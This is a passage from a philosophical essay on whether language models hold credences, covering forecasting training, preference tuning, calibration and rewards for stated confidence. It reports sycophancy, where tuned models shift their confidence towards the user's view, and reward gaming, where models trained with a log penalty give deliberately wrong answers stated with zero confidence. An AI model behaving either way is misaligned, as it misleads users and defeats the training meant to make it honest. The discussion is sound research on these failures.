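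A model's confidence could also affect how long it searches. A model in FutureWorld might keep searching while its estimate is close to 0.5 and stop once the evidence is decisive. Han and colleagues measured how good the forecasts were, but forecasts could improve through better searching even if the model had no such stopping rule. The forecaster in *AlphaBet* (2026) can keep a notebook as it makes predictions on successive dates, and part of its reward depends on whether the notebook agrees with its forecast. A number in the notebook could affect what the model does later, but agreement between the notebook and the forecast doesn't show that it does.

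If a model has a single credence in a proposition, its answers to closely related questions should largely agree. Scoring events, unlike scoring text, favours this agreement because Joyce's dominance argument then applies to the model's scores. But a reward that scores each answer separately doesn't directly penalise disagreement between answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes training language models on forecasting questions generated from the news, with a reward that combined accuracy and a version of the Brier score. A post on the resulting model, *OpenForecaster*, reports that on one measure, training reduced logical violations by 15 per cent overall and by 75 per cent for questions joined by "and", but increased violations between a question and its negation by 46 per cent. This doesn't rule out credences, since people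 are incoherent too, but it suggests that a model's forecasts can improve without it using a single degree of confidence for both a question and its negation.

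## Chat models tuned on human ratings

After a chat model has learned to predict text, it is rewarded when people prefer its answers, whereas a forecasting model is rewarded according to how events turn out. Philosophers who doubt that text prediction can make truth the standard for a network's states tend to think that this later tuning can. But preference tuning does not use a proper scoring rule, so the stage of training that is supposed to connect a model with the truth also drops the kind of rule that made its probabilities accurate about anything.

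### From ratings to truth

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, developers first choose prompts, including factual questions with a single true answer. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and human workers rank them by norms such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. A second network, the reward model, learns from the rankings to predict how people would rank any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chat model on the preferences without a separate reward model. DPO includes a constraint that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, so that it keeps writing fluently.

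Hofweber and colleagues deny that a base model has beliefs, because its states only have to help it fit text. They argue that tuning changes this if raters reward truthful answers. The algorithm then selects internal states partly because they contribute to truthfulness, so truth becomes part of the standard for judging whether those states are correct. A state that misrepresents the world would be defective for that reason, as a false belief is.

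Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a more limited conclusion, which concerns representation and leaves open whether chat models believe or understand anything. In their view tuning for truthfulness gives a model the ultimate function of producing factually correct statements, and a model that produces a false one has failed at it. They add that this holds only in the domains where raters put weight on accuracy. Helpfulness and harmlessness also involve the world, they suggest, since advice on a dripping tap is helpful only if the tap stops dripping. (The rater, of course, seldom sees the tap.)

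Tuning on human ratings doesn't remove the old standard of matching text. Suppose that a tuned model leans towards "yes" both when asked whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and when asked whether it is not visible. The model is incoherent if its states are supposed to be true, but it is doing well if they are supposed to match text in which people agree with whatever they are asked. Hofweber and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell which standard applies to present models. A theory on which only recent history fixes a function doesn't settle the question in favour of truth, because a constraint that holds the model near its earlier behaviour is part of that history and preserves the match with text.

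### The Minimal Assent Connection

Even if tuned models have beliefs, a credence also needs a strength. Hofweber and colleagues measure it by the Minimal Assent Connection, the ratio that Keeling and Street's example of "probably" put under pressure. Let $A$ be the total probability of every way of agreeing when someone asks the model whether $p$ is the case, including whole phrases such as "I couldn't agree more", and let $D$ be the total for ways of disagreeing. The model's credence in $p$ is then

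$$\frac{A}{A+D} .$$

The denominator matters for chat models because they often decline to answer. If asked whether a medicine is safe, a model might give probability 0.30 to agreeing, 0.10 to disagreeing and 0.60 to saying that it cannot address the question. Its credence on this definition is 0.75. Without the denominator it would be 0.30, which would wrongly suggest a belief that the medicine is probably unsafe. Hofweber and colleagues want a definition that applies to any model as it stands, so they don't avoid refusals by forcing a choice between "yes" and "no", which would mean changing the model or the prompt. For practical work they suggest counting only "yes" and "no" in the ratio. How close this comes to the full definition has to be tested and may vary between models.

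The credence in not-$p$ comes from a separate question, so the two credences need not add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues intend this, because if the definition made every model coherent, coherence could not be a norm that a model might violate.

Hofweber and colleagues limit the definition to revealed belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers, and say that it fails for a model that can lie. This limit matters for tuned models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, in which models shift their confidence to agree with what the user believes. If raters reward agreement, the probability of "yes" rises for a reason unrelated to $p$, and the ratio changes as it would if the model had become more confident. Hofweber and colleagues also say that a stronger belief is harder to give up given new evidence,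 but the ratio records only how a model would answer now.

### What the reward does to a probability

The effect of tuning on these numbers follows from what it maximises. Take one prompt, and let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that the base model gives to answer $x$ and $r(x)$ the reward for that answer. In the standard set-up, tuning looks for new probabilities $p(x)$ that make the following as large as possible:

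$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)\;-\;\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} .$$

The left-hand sum is the average reward. The right-hand one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new model from the base model, and $\beta$ is a number that developers choose to set how much a departure costs. Now define

$$p^*(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta} .$$

Solving this for $r(x)$ and putting the result into the objective turns it into

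$$\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p^*(x)} .$$

The term with $Z$ does not depend on $p$, and the divergence is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$. So the best tuned model gives each answer its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The second answer's weight becomes $0.4\times e^{2}$, or 2.96, while the first's stays at 0.6. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.17 for the first answer and 0.83 for the second. These probabilities score 0.63 on the objective, compared with 0.40 for keeping the base model's probabilities and 0.54 for always giving the second answer.

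The 0.83 does not estimate any frequency, because writers gave the second answer 40 per cent of the time and the reward was higher for it every time. The table shows how the result depends on $\beta$. Its last column covers a harder case, in which the model cannot distinguish between many questions, the answer is right for 70 per cent of them, and the base model already gives that answer a probability of 0.7.

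| $\beta$ | Answer always right, base probability 0.4 | Answer right 70 per cent of the time, base probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

In the last column, the base model's probabilities were exactly right, and every value of $\beta$ makes the model overconfident. This happens because the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward equals the probability the model gave to the right answer. This is the linear score, which Gneiting and Raftery use as an example of an improper rule. On its own, it would push the model to certainty, and only the penalty for leaving the base model keeps it from getting there.

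Gibbard's point about truth and scoring rules applies here almost unchanged. A reward for true answers favours more probability on truths and less on falsehoods, which is all that a concern for truth alone requires. Yet the expected reward is highest when the model gives probability 1 to an answer that is right seven times in ten. Hofweber and colleagues move from the aim of truth to the Brier score, and from there to Joyce's argument for coherence. They can fairly say that the Brier score is the right way to *assess* a credence once a model has one. But tuning for truthful answers did not shape the model's probabilities by that score, so it cannot have given them the function of doing well on it.

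The formula for $p^*$ has the form of Bayes' theorem, with the base probability as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the strength of the evidence. This supports reading the tuned probability as a credence that reflects what the raters know only if someone sets the reward so that $e^{r/\beta}$ matches the real strength of the evidence, and ordinary preference tuning doesn't attempt this. With a reward of 1 and $\beta$ at 0.5, tuning has the same effect as updating on evidence that is 7.4 times as likely if the second answer is correct. Halving $\beta$ raises the factor to 55, although nobody has learned anything new. Hofweber and colleagues describe tuning as an external modification rather than a rational change of belief. In their view, it can leave the model with beliefs that ought to cohere, but it is not a response to evidence on the model's part.

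### Calibration before and after tuning

If tuning works as the formula predicts, chat models should be less well calibrated than the base models they came from. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the usual source for this claim. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* summarises the evidence that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that tuning worsens their calibration even when it improves their accuracy.

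Later research has found the same pattern in free answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures calibration over meanings, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. By this measure, base models were remarkably well calibrated, including some with a billion weights or fewer. Models tuned to follow instructions could be overconfident, which according to the paper is to be expected from training that maximises reward. Base models also lost their calibration, becoming underconfident, when they reasoned step by step before answering.

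The good results for base models are weaker evidence about credences than they seem. On ordinary test questions, the answer that writers usually give is also the true one, so a model that matches the text will also match the facts. A test made up of popular falsehoods would distinguish matching the text from matching the facts. Direct comparisons also require both the base and tuned versions of a model, and the ones here use open models such as Mistral-7B and Llama 2, which are now several generations old.

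Before developers bring in any ratings, they usually train the base model on examples of good replies. This stage uses log loss, yet *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds that it too can harm calibration, and links the problem to differences between the example replies and the questions later used to test the model. The paper's remedy is label smoothing, which sets the target for the word that occurred slightly below 1 and divides the rest among the other words. If the target is 0.9 and there are two options, the probability that minimises the loss for a word that occurs 70 per cent of the time is 0.66. Label smoothing therefore makes the rule improper, but it reduced calibration error for every model and dataset in the study, with little loss of accuracy. A strictly proper rule fixes where the optimum lies on the training data,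 but it does not ensure good calibration on other kinds of question, where the small distortion introduced by label smoothing can offset a larger, unintended one.

Some of the miscalibration may come from the conversational format rather than the model's view of the facts. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested tuned models only in the chat format, where replies tend to open with "Certainly" or "Sure" and the probability of the first token is a poor guide to accuracy. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. A credence in a proposition should not rise just because the proposition is attributed to the model instead of the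 user, although people also favour their own answers, sometimes with good reason, because they remember how they arrived at them.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same question, and found that differences between wordings consistently accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers. To illustrate, suppose one model says "yes" 80 per cent of the time to each of five paraphrases, while another always says "yes" to four of them and never to the fifth. Both say "yes" 80 per cent of the time overall, but the first model's answers vary within each wording, and the second's vary only between wordings. At least in this pair of models, tuning made it harder to answer Keeling and Street's question of which wording reveals a model's credence.

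### Marks for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute models' falsehoods partly to the way people grade models. Falsehoods first arise because a base model cannot tell some false statements from facts. If nothing in its corpus settles the height of an obscure church tower, for example, it may be unable to tell a plausible wrong figure from the right one. Falsehoods then survive tuning because most tests give one mark for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right gets 0.1 marks on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so it maximises its expected score by always guessing.

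*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that mark a model's single best answer right or wrong, among them GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. This marking amounts to the zero-one score, so a model gets the same mark for an answer whether it is 51 or 99 per cent sure of it.

A model that guesses still performs the function that Coelho Mollo and Millière ascribe to chat models. Guessing produces more true statements than silence does, but also more false ones, so whether it is a fault depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. Right-or-wrong grading treats the two as equally bad. The same feedback can therefore make a model's *answers* truth-directed without rewarding it for tracking how likely they are to be true.

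Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing tests are scored, because adding new tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place on the tests that developers care about most. Suppose a right answer earns one mark, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero. With a chance $q$ of being right, answering earns $q-3(1-q)$ on average, which is positive only when $q$ is above 0.75. The model then does better if something in it distinguishes 0.7 from 0.8, but it gains nothing by distinguishing 0.8 from 0.99, just as the frog that snaps at anything above 0.25 gains nothing from finer distinctions. If the penalty varied from question to question and the model could see it, many thresholds would matter, and training would favour an internal estimate that was accurate throughout its range.

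### When the raters are wrong

Hofweber and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument: ratings connect a model to what the raters believe and not directly to the truth. They reply only that perception raises a similar worry, since our senses connect us to how things appear.

Preference tuning does use a proper scoring rule at one point, but this strengthens the objection. The reward model usually learns by log loss to predict which of two answers a rater will prefer. If 80 per cent of raters prefer an answer, the best reward model scores it $\log(0.8/0.2)$ higher than the other answer. Suppose that 80 per cent of raters share the popular belief that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and that the base model gives "visible" a probability of 0.8 because 80 per cent of writers say so. With $\beta$ at 1, tuning counts the same mistake twice, multiplying the base model's odds of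 4 to 1 by the raters' odds of 4 to 1. The result is 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

Coelho Mollo and Millière respond to a related objection, that chat models make too many errors for their function to be truth. They reply that a state can often fail at its function, as Papineau's eagle alarm does. This is correct, but the alarm exists because of real eagles, so the presence of an eagle is the right standard for it even if it often fails. It is doubtful whether human ratings make truth the standard for chat models. If raters reward whatever seems true to them, a match with their opinions explains the model's success better than a match with the facts, just as a match with the text did for base models.

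How raters judge answers affects what a chat model learns from their ratings. If they look up each answer, a false answer loses reward because it is false, and occasional rating mistakes don't change what the model is learning to track. If they go by whether an answer sounds right, the reward depends on their impressions, and one would expect the model to learn sycophancy. Coelho Mollo and Millière's restriction to domains where raters stressed accuracy should therefore also require that the raters had some way of finding out whether an answer was true.

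Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects even this version. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals without language, which selection tested by whether they fed and escaped. Cojocariu argues that a language model's history connects it to the world only through human raters, whereas the theory describes a direct connection. A paper at ICML 2026 raises a similar objection to tuning on human labels. The sniffer dog suggests that this objection goes too far, because a person also decides what counts as success for the dog, and the dog still learns about drugs. But the dog can smell the drugs, while a chat model can respond only to the text in front of it and to what its weights retain from other text. It can therefore track the truth of an answer only as far as that text indicates it.

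The model may also track something that no human concept fits. In a later comment on their article, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model might represent features of the world that matter for reward without dividing things up as people do. A state that responded to "the sort of claim that survives a careful check" would agree with truth on most questions but differ from it where checks are unreliable. If the ratings did not cover those questions, they could not favour either content over the other.

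Better raters would remove much of this uncertainty about what a chat model's answers are supposed to match, but they would not correct the model's probabilities. Even if raters checked every answer and never made a mistake, a reward of 1 for true answers and 0 for false ones would, with $\beta$ at 0.5, move a model's probability from a correct 0.7 to 0.84.

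## Models rewarded for accurate statements of confidence

Several groups of researchers have had models state their confidence as a percentage after each answer, and have used a proper scoring rule to score that percentage by whether the answer was right. The score depends on the facts, as it does when developers train a model on the outcomes of elections. But unlike a forecaster, who cannot change who wins an election, these models also write the answers, so they affect whether the answers are right.

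### Scoring the written number

Damani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a base model with seven billion weights on 20,000 questions. The reward was one point for a right answer, minus a Brier penalty. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it, so some answers deserved much more confidence than others. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

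Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply gradient descent directly to the score. At the point where the model writes its percentage, let $q_i$ be the probability that it writes $i$ per cent, and let $y$ be 1 if its answer was right and 0 if not. The loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2 .$$

Suppose an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right. A model that always writes "70%" has an expected Brier loss of 0.21. A model that chooses at random, writing "100%" seven times in ten and "0%" otherwise, has an expected loss of 0.42, although its percentages have the same average. The model therefore minimises its loss by giving the numeral "70" a token probability of 1, and the meaning of the numeral, rather than its token probability, expresses the confidence of 0.7.

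*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used log loss instead. The model gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the researchers limited the penalty at both ends, where log loss can be infinite. The model wrote its answer first, and the reward applied only to the confidence number that followed.

The table compares models with and without this training. Damani and colleagues compare their model with one rewarded only for right answers. The other two comparisons are with the original chat model, a version of Llama in both cases.

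| Study and test questions | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Calibration error without | Calibration error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, familiar type | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Same model, six unfamiliar sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Li and colleagues, familiar type | 36.2% | 33.2% | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Same model, four unfamiliar sets | 65.6% | 63.6% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
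| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, familiar type | 63.1% | 63.1% | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Same model, medical questions | 50.7% | 51.6% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Same model, common-sense questions | 68.6% | 71.6% | 0.28 | 0.29 |

On familiar questions, the models' stated confidence became very accurate, and they gave only slightly fewer right answers. Their confidence was less reliable on other questions, and calibration error on the common-sense questions did not improve. Results also varied between models. When Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model, its calibration error on familiar questions fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. None of the trained models had more than about nine billion weights, far fewer than the leading chatbots.

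A model can also look well calibrated by luck. Damani and colleagues' comparison model gave all its answers a confidence of 85 to 100 per cent, and on one set of common-sense questions about 90 per cent of them were right. A better way to test whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is to measure the probability that a right answer gets a higher number than a wrong one. Random numbers would score 0.5. On the familiar questions, training raised the score from 0.50 to 0.69 in Damani and colleagues' study and from 0.59 to 0.86 in Bani-Harouni and colleagues'.

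### Why the reward must also pay for being right

Suppose that a model's answer has a chance $p$ of being right, and that the model honestly states $p$ as its confidence. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, it earns on average

$$p\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]-(1-p)\,p^2 \;=\; p-p(1-p) \;=\; p^2 .$$

This rises with $p$, so a better answer always pays more. If log loss replaces the Brier penalty, the average becomes

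$$p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which does not always rise with $p$. The table gives both, along with a version that doubles the Brier penalty.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier penalty | Double Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

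With the log penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right gets a reward of −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong gets 0 if the model gives it no confidence. If the model's best answer has less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right, the model gets a higher average reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating no confidence in it.

The reason is that the log penalty for an unexpected success can be larger than the point for a right answer. At a stated confidence of 10 per cent, a right answer scores $1+\log 0.1$, or −1.30, while a wrong one scores −0.11. With the single Brier penalty, a right answer always scores $2c$ more than a wrong one at the same stated confidence $c$. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper rule with a bounded penalty can be made to score right answers above wrong ones if the reward for right answers is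 large enough. No finite reward is large enough for log loss, unless developers set a minimum stated confidence above 0.

They also tested this on a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also answer "−1", which was never right. With the log penalty, it learned to answer "−1" with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34 per cent of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. On their ordinary questions, accuracy did not collapse under the log penalty and was 59.5 per cent.

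Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found the problem on ordinary questions too, using a smaller model. On a question set like the one Damani and colleagues trained on, a model rewarded only for right answers got 63 per cent of the easy questions and 21 per cent of the hard ones right. Adding a single Brier penalty left these figures almost unchanged, at 63 and 20 per cent, but a double Brier penalty lowered them to 53 and 10 per cent, and a log penalty to 20 and 2 per cent. Accuracy fell proportionally more on the hard questions, where the best available answer was less likely to be right, and some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On other question sets, the same rewards sometimes did little harm and sometimes reduced accuracy almost to zero.

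Each of these penalties is proper, but propriety concerns only which confidence to state for a given answer, not which answer to give. A system that chooses the answer to be scored can therefore gain accuracy by changing whether that answer is right, much as Greaves's Emily changes the facts when she takes the bribe.

Another way to prevent this is to fix the answer before scoring the stated confidence, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did. Damani and colleagues tried a Brier penalty with no reward for correct answers. Accuracy fell to zero when training could change the whole response, but stayed at 62.0 per cent, with a calibration error of 0.08, when training could change only the analysis and the stated confidence.

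When a model states a confidence of 0 in a deliberately useless answer, that confidence is accurate, and training kept it because it was accurate. But the model has changed its answer to suit the number, whereas a credence is supposed to fit the facts. Good scores in training therefore support the claim that the number functions as a credence only if the model got them by adjusting the number to the answer.

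Damani and colleagues' reward can also be derived from decisions about whether to answer a question. Suppose a quiz gives $1-t$ points for a right answer, deducts $t$ points for a wrong one, and gives nothing for abstaining. Someone who relies on a confidence $c$ will answer whenever $c$ is above $t$. If every $t$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, her average score is $c-c^2/2$ when her answer is right and $-c^2/2$ when it is wrong. Damani and colleagues' reward is exactly twice this score. Tan and colleagues show more generally that mixtures of such quizzes reward both right answers and honest confidence. Training thus rewards the number as if it guided choices about when to answer, but nothing has to make those choices during training.

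### The number and the state behind it

If learning can give anything a function, this training gives one to the confidence number the model writes. The reward depended on how that number compared with whether the answer was right, and this feedback shaped how the model produces the number.

"Right" here means right according to the answer key. On their training questions, Damani and colleagues required an exact match with the key, so a true answer in different words counted as wrong. Bani-Harouni and colleagues accepted answers that shared enough words with the key. If differences in wording are predictable, training will lower the model's confidence in some true answers. The gap between the key and the truth is smaller than the gap between popular opinion and the truth about the Great Wall, but the number's function is still to match the key.

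A written number is also a report. When a person says "80 per cent", she normally has a degree of confidence that she would have had even if she had said nothing. Training could give a function to a similar state inside a model, provided the model computes the number from that state.

But a model could write good numbers from cruder cues, such as the subject of the question. Suppose it correctly answers 90 per cent of film questions and 30 per cent of medieval law questions, and sees equal numbers of each. If it writes "90%" for every film question and "30%" for every law question, its average Brier score is 0.15, compared with 0.24 if it writes "60%" every time (lower is better). The numbers would be perfectly calibrated for each subject, but a "90%" on who directed Fight Club would reflect the model's record on film questions and none of its evidence about that particular answer. The Brier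 score would reward finer distinctions within each subject, but training might stop before the model learned them.

Two results from Li and colleagues suggest that training a model to state confidence in percentages can also improve how it expresses confidence in words. After this training, they asked the model to describe its confidence as high, medium or low. The chance that a right answer got a higher description than a wrong one was 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the original model. They also asked it to express uncertainty in ordinary sentences, which GPT-4o translated into percentages. The calibration error was 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the original model. If training had only taught the model which numeral to write after which kind of question, we would have no reason to expect its words to improve. Training probably changed something that affects both the numerals and the words,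 although it could still be a fairly crude estimate of how hard the question is.

Much of the information needed to state confidence accurately was already in the models' activations before training. Li and colleagues kept one model's weights fixed and trained a single extra layer to estimate confidence from its last activations. On familiar questions, this layer had a calibration error of 0.06, against 0.04 for the fully trained model, and ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' probe was similarly well calibrated on familiar questions, but on the medical questions its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.11 for their trained model.

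Chat models often fail to put such information into words. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), tuned models with three to nine billion weights state close to the maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. It cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the directions in a model's activations that carry calibration and stated confidence are at right angles, so a change along one need not affect the other. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small circuit in the network, and reports that intervening on this circuit substantially improved calibration. These results are consistent with a chat model having an internal state that is better informed than the percentage it gives. Training on a proper scoring rule could improve the percentage by connecting it to that state, or by building a separate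 mechanism for producing accurate percentages.

The internal state with the most information about whether an answer is correct may not be the state that produced the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes experiments that altered a model's activations at different points in the text. Changes just before the answer had no effect on the confidence the model later stated, but changes just after it had a substantial effect. This suggests that the model computes its stated confidence in a separate check of how well the answer fits the question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that activations just before the answer predict stated confidence, but this is a correlation, so stated confidence may not depend on those activations. The paper treats stated confidence and a measure based on token probabilities as each reflecting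 part of the information in a single internal state.

There is also disagreement about what the check measures. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that stated confidence mainly reflects how committed a model is to its answer. If so, improving the wording of the report would not be enough. Training with a proper score would have to change what the underlying state responds to, or make the stated number depend on a different state. Repeating the intervention experiments on the same model before and after such training could show which change occurred. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning, but that too is a written report.

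A model could still form a credence by checking an answer after giving it, as people sometimes do when they blurt something out and only then consider whether they believe it. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model to state its confidence in answers written by GPT-4o. The Llama model's average calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own statements of confidence. The Llama model could not have been reporting how GPT-4o produced the answers. It may have judged whether they were true, as a credence requires, or learned which questions GPT-4o tends to get wrong.

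If only one answer to a question can be right, a coherent person's credences in the different answers add up to no more than 1. Damani and colleagues tested whether the model's confidence meets this condition by sampling many answers to each question and adding up its average confidence in each distinct answer. The totals stayed close to 1 on familiar questions but rose above 1 on unfamiliar ones, though by less than for the model rewarded only for right answers. As with the forecasting models, the reward never directly penalises a model for being 70 per cent confident on one occasion that Australia's capital is Sydney and 60 per cent confident on another that it is Canberra. So on unfamiliar questions, the model does not seem to be reporting a single division of confidence among the possible answers.

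### What "80%" inherits from human speech

A written "80%" might have a function even without this training. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Jumbly Grindrod finds it implausible that language models are a source of mental content, but argues that their words are meaningful because they depend on a language that already exists. An ant that happens to trace the shape of a sentence in the sand has not used the sentence, whereas a model's words come from human language.

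Grindrod applies Millikan's account of public language, among other theories. On that account, a form of words has the function that explains why speakers keep using it and hearers keep responding to it. People keep saying "I'm 80 per cent sure" largely because it helps listeners decide how much to rely on a claim. Models learned the phrase from people who used it this way. So even a base model's "80%" plausibly inherits the function of marking claims that are right about 80 per cent of the time, although log loss on text doesn't measure whether the number matches the facts.

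The function that a confidence statement inherits from English is different from the one it gets from training on a proper score. If developers reversed the scale, so that the reward treated "20%" as a confidence of 0.8, training would give "20%" the function of marking answers that are probably right. In English it would still mark answers that are probably wrong, so a user who knew nothing about the training would be badly misled. On the ordinary scale the two functions agree, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

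Inheriting a function from language does not give a model credences. A press officer who reads out "we are 80 per cent sure that the bridge is safe" is reporting the engineers' confidence. Her words are meaningful, and the estimate can be a bad one, even if she has no opinion about the bridge. A base model's "80%" could be meaningful in the same way without reporting anyone's confidence. It would then lack another function the phrase has in human speech, which is to tell listeners how sure the speaker is.

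### Imitating a calibrated speaker

Keeling and Street quote a related worry from Stephanie Lin and colleagues, that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. This would not satisfy researchers who want honest models, because they want the model's stated probabilities to express its own confidence.

A model that just copies people's stated confidence does badly under a proper scoring rule. Suppose that chemists are right about 90 per cent of one kind of question and say so, while the model is right about half of them. If the model copies their "90%", its expected Brier score is 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by writing "50%". To score well, it has to fit its numbers to the accuracy of its own answers, which no chemist in the corpus was describing. Before training, Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model mostly gave its confidence as 8 or more out of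 10. Afterwards, its numbers covered a much wider range and followed its accuracy.

Most of the improvement in calibration remained even when the model did not write out its doubts. Damani and colleagues told their trained model to skip its analysis of possible errors, and its calibration error on familiar questions rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The model rewarded only for right answers had an error of 0.37, which fell only to 0.34 when it was asked to write such an analysis.

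A subtler version of the worry is that the model writes the number a careful judge would give after reading its answer. No actual judge supplies that number, so the network must contain whatever separates good answers from bad. Similarly, an actor who plays a chess master and wins real games must be able to play chess. But an actor can also play a confident character without being confident, and to find out how confident he is, we would look at what he does when he isn't performing. For a model, we would check whether the state that produces "80%" affects anything besides the number it writes.

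## Whether models act on their probabilities

Researchers have tested whether a model's confidence affects its decisions by having models place bets, diagnose patients, and choose whether to answer a question or decline. On Millikan's theory, a state gets its content partly from the mechanism that uses it, and Gibbard explains the value of accurate credences by how they help us act. The program that picks the next token already uses the model's token probabilities.

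### The sampler

The sampler, the program that picks each token, usually draws it at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of rain does not randomly leave her umbrella at home 30 per cent of the time. Suppose that carrying the umbrella causes her 1 unit of inconvenience and getting wet causes 10. She should take it whenever the chance of rain is above 10 per cent. If the chance is 70 per cent, always taking the umbrella causes 1 unit of inconvenience a day. Taking it on a random 70 per cent of days causes, on average, 0.7 units a day from carrying it and $0.3\times0.7\times10=2.1$ from getting wet, or 2.8 in all.

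A person's choice depends on her confidence and on what is at stake, but the stakes don't affect how the sampler picks a model's tokens. Developers can also set the sampler to pick the most likely token every time, but then it treats a top token with probability 0.51 the same as one with probability 0.99.

Random sampling suits a different purpose, reproducing the mix of continuations found in the relevant writing. For that, the probabilities only have to match how often words occur. So if the sampler is the consumer in Millikan's sense, that supports the view that token probabilities are about text.

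A defender of credences can reply that the sampler is added after training on text. That training scores the probabilities without drawing any tokens, and the rest of the network might make better use of the same information. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain that information in these networks flows only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. The token probabilities are computed at the end, so no layer can use them in choosing that token. For the next token, the network receives the sampled token without its probability, but it can still use many of the activations that led to that probability.

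When a model makes a decision, its activations are a better place to look for a credence than its token probabilities. A model that decides well whether to take an umbrella should give the word "take" a probability close to 1 even if the chance of rain is only 0.7, because the token probability is the probability of a choice. If the model has a credence of 0.7 in rain, that credence must be in the activations that produced the choice.

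### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for counting an internal state as a belief, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the state to be right about questions on which the model ought to have true beliefs. If the state comes in degrees, a strictly proper scoring rule measures how accurate it is. *Coherence* requires the state to nearly obey the laws of probability, to cover combinations such as "A and B", and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a probe that identified true sentences more than 80 per cent of the time. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.

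*Uniformity* requires the model to store truth in the same way whether the subject is cities or plants. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt this criterion partly because researchers could not otherwise read the model's beliefs on a new subject. *Use* requires the model to rely on the state when it works out what to write, as people rely on beliefs. A successful probe doesn't establish this. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe could recover the list of moves from an Othello network and compute the board from them, even if the network never did.

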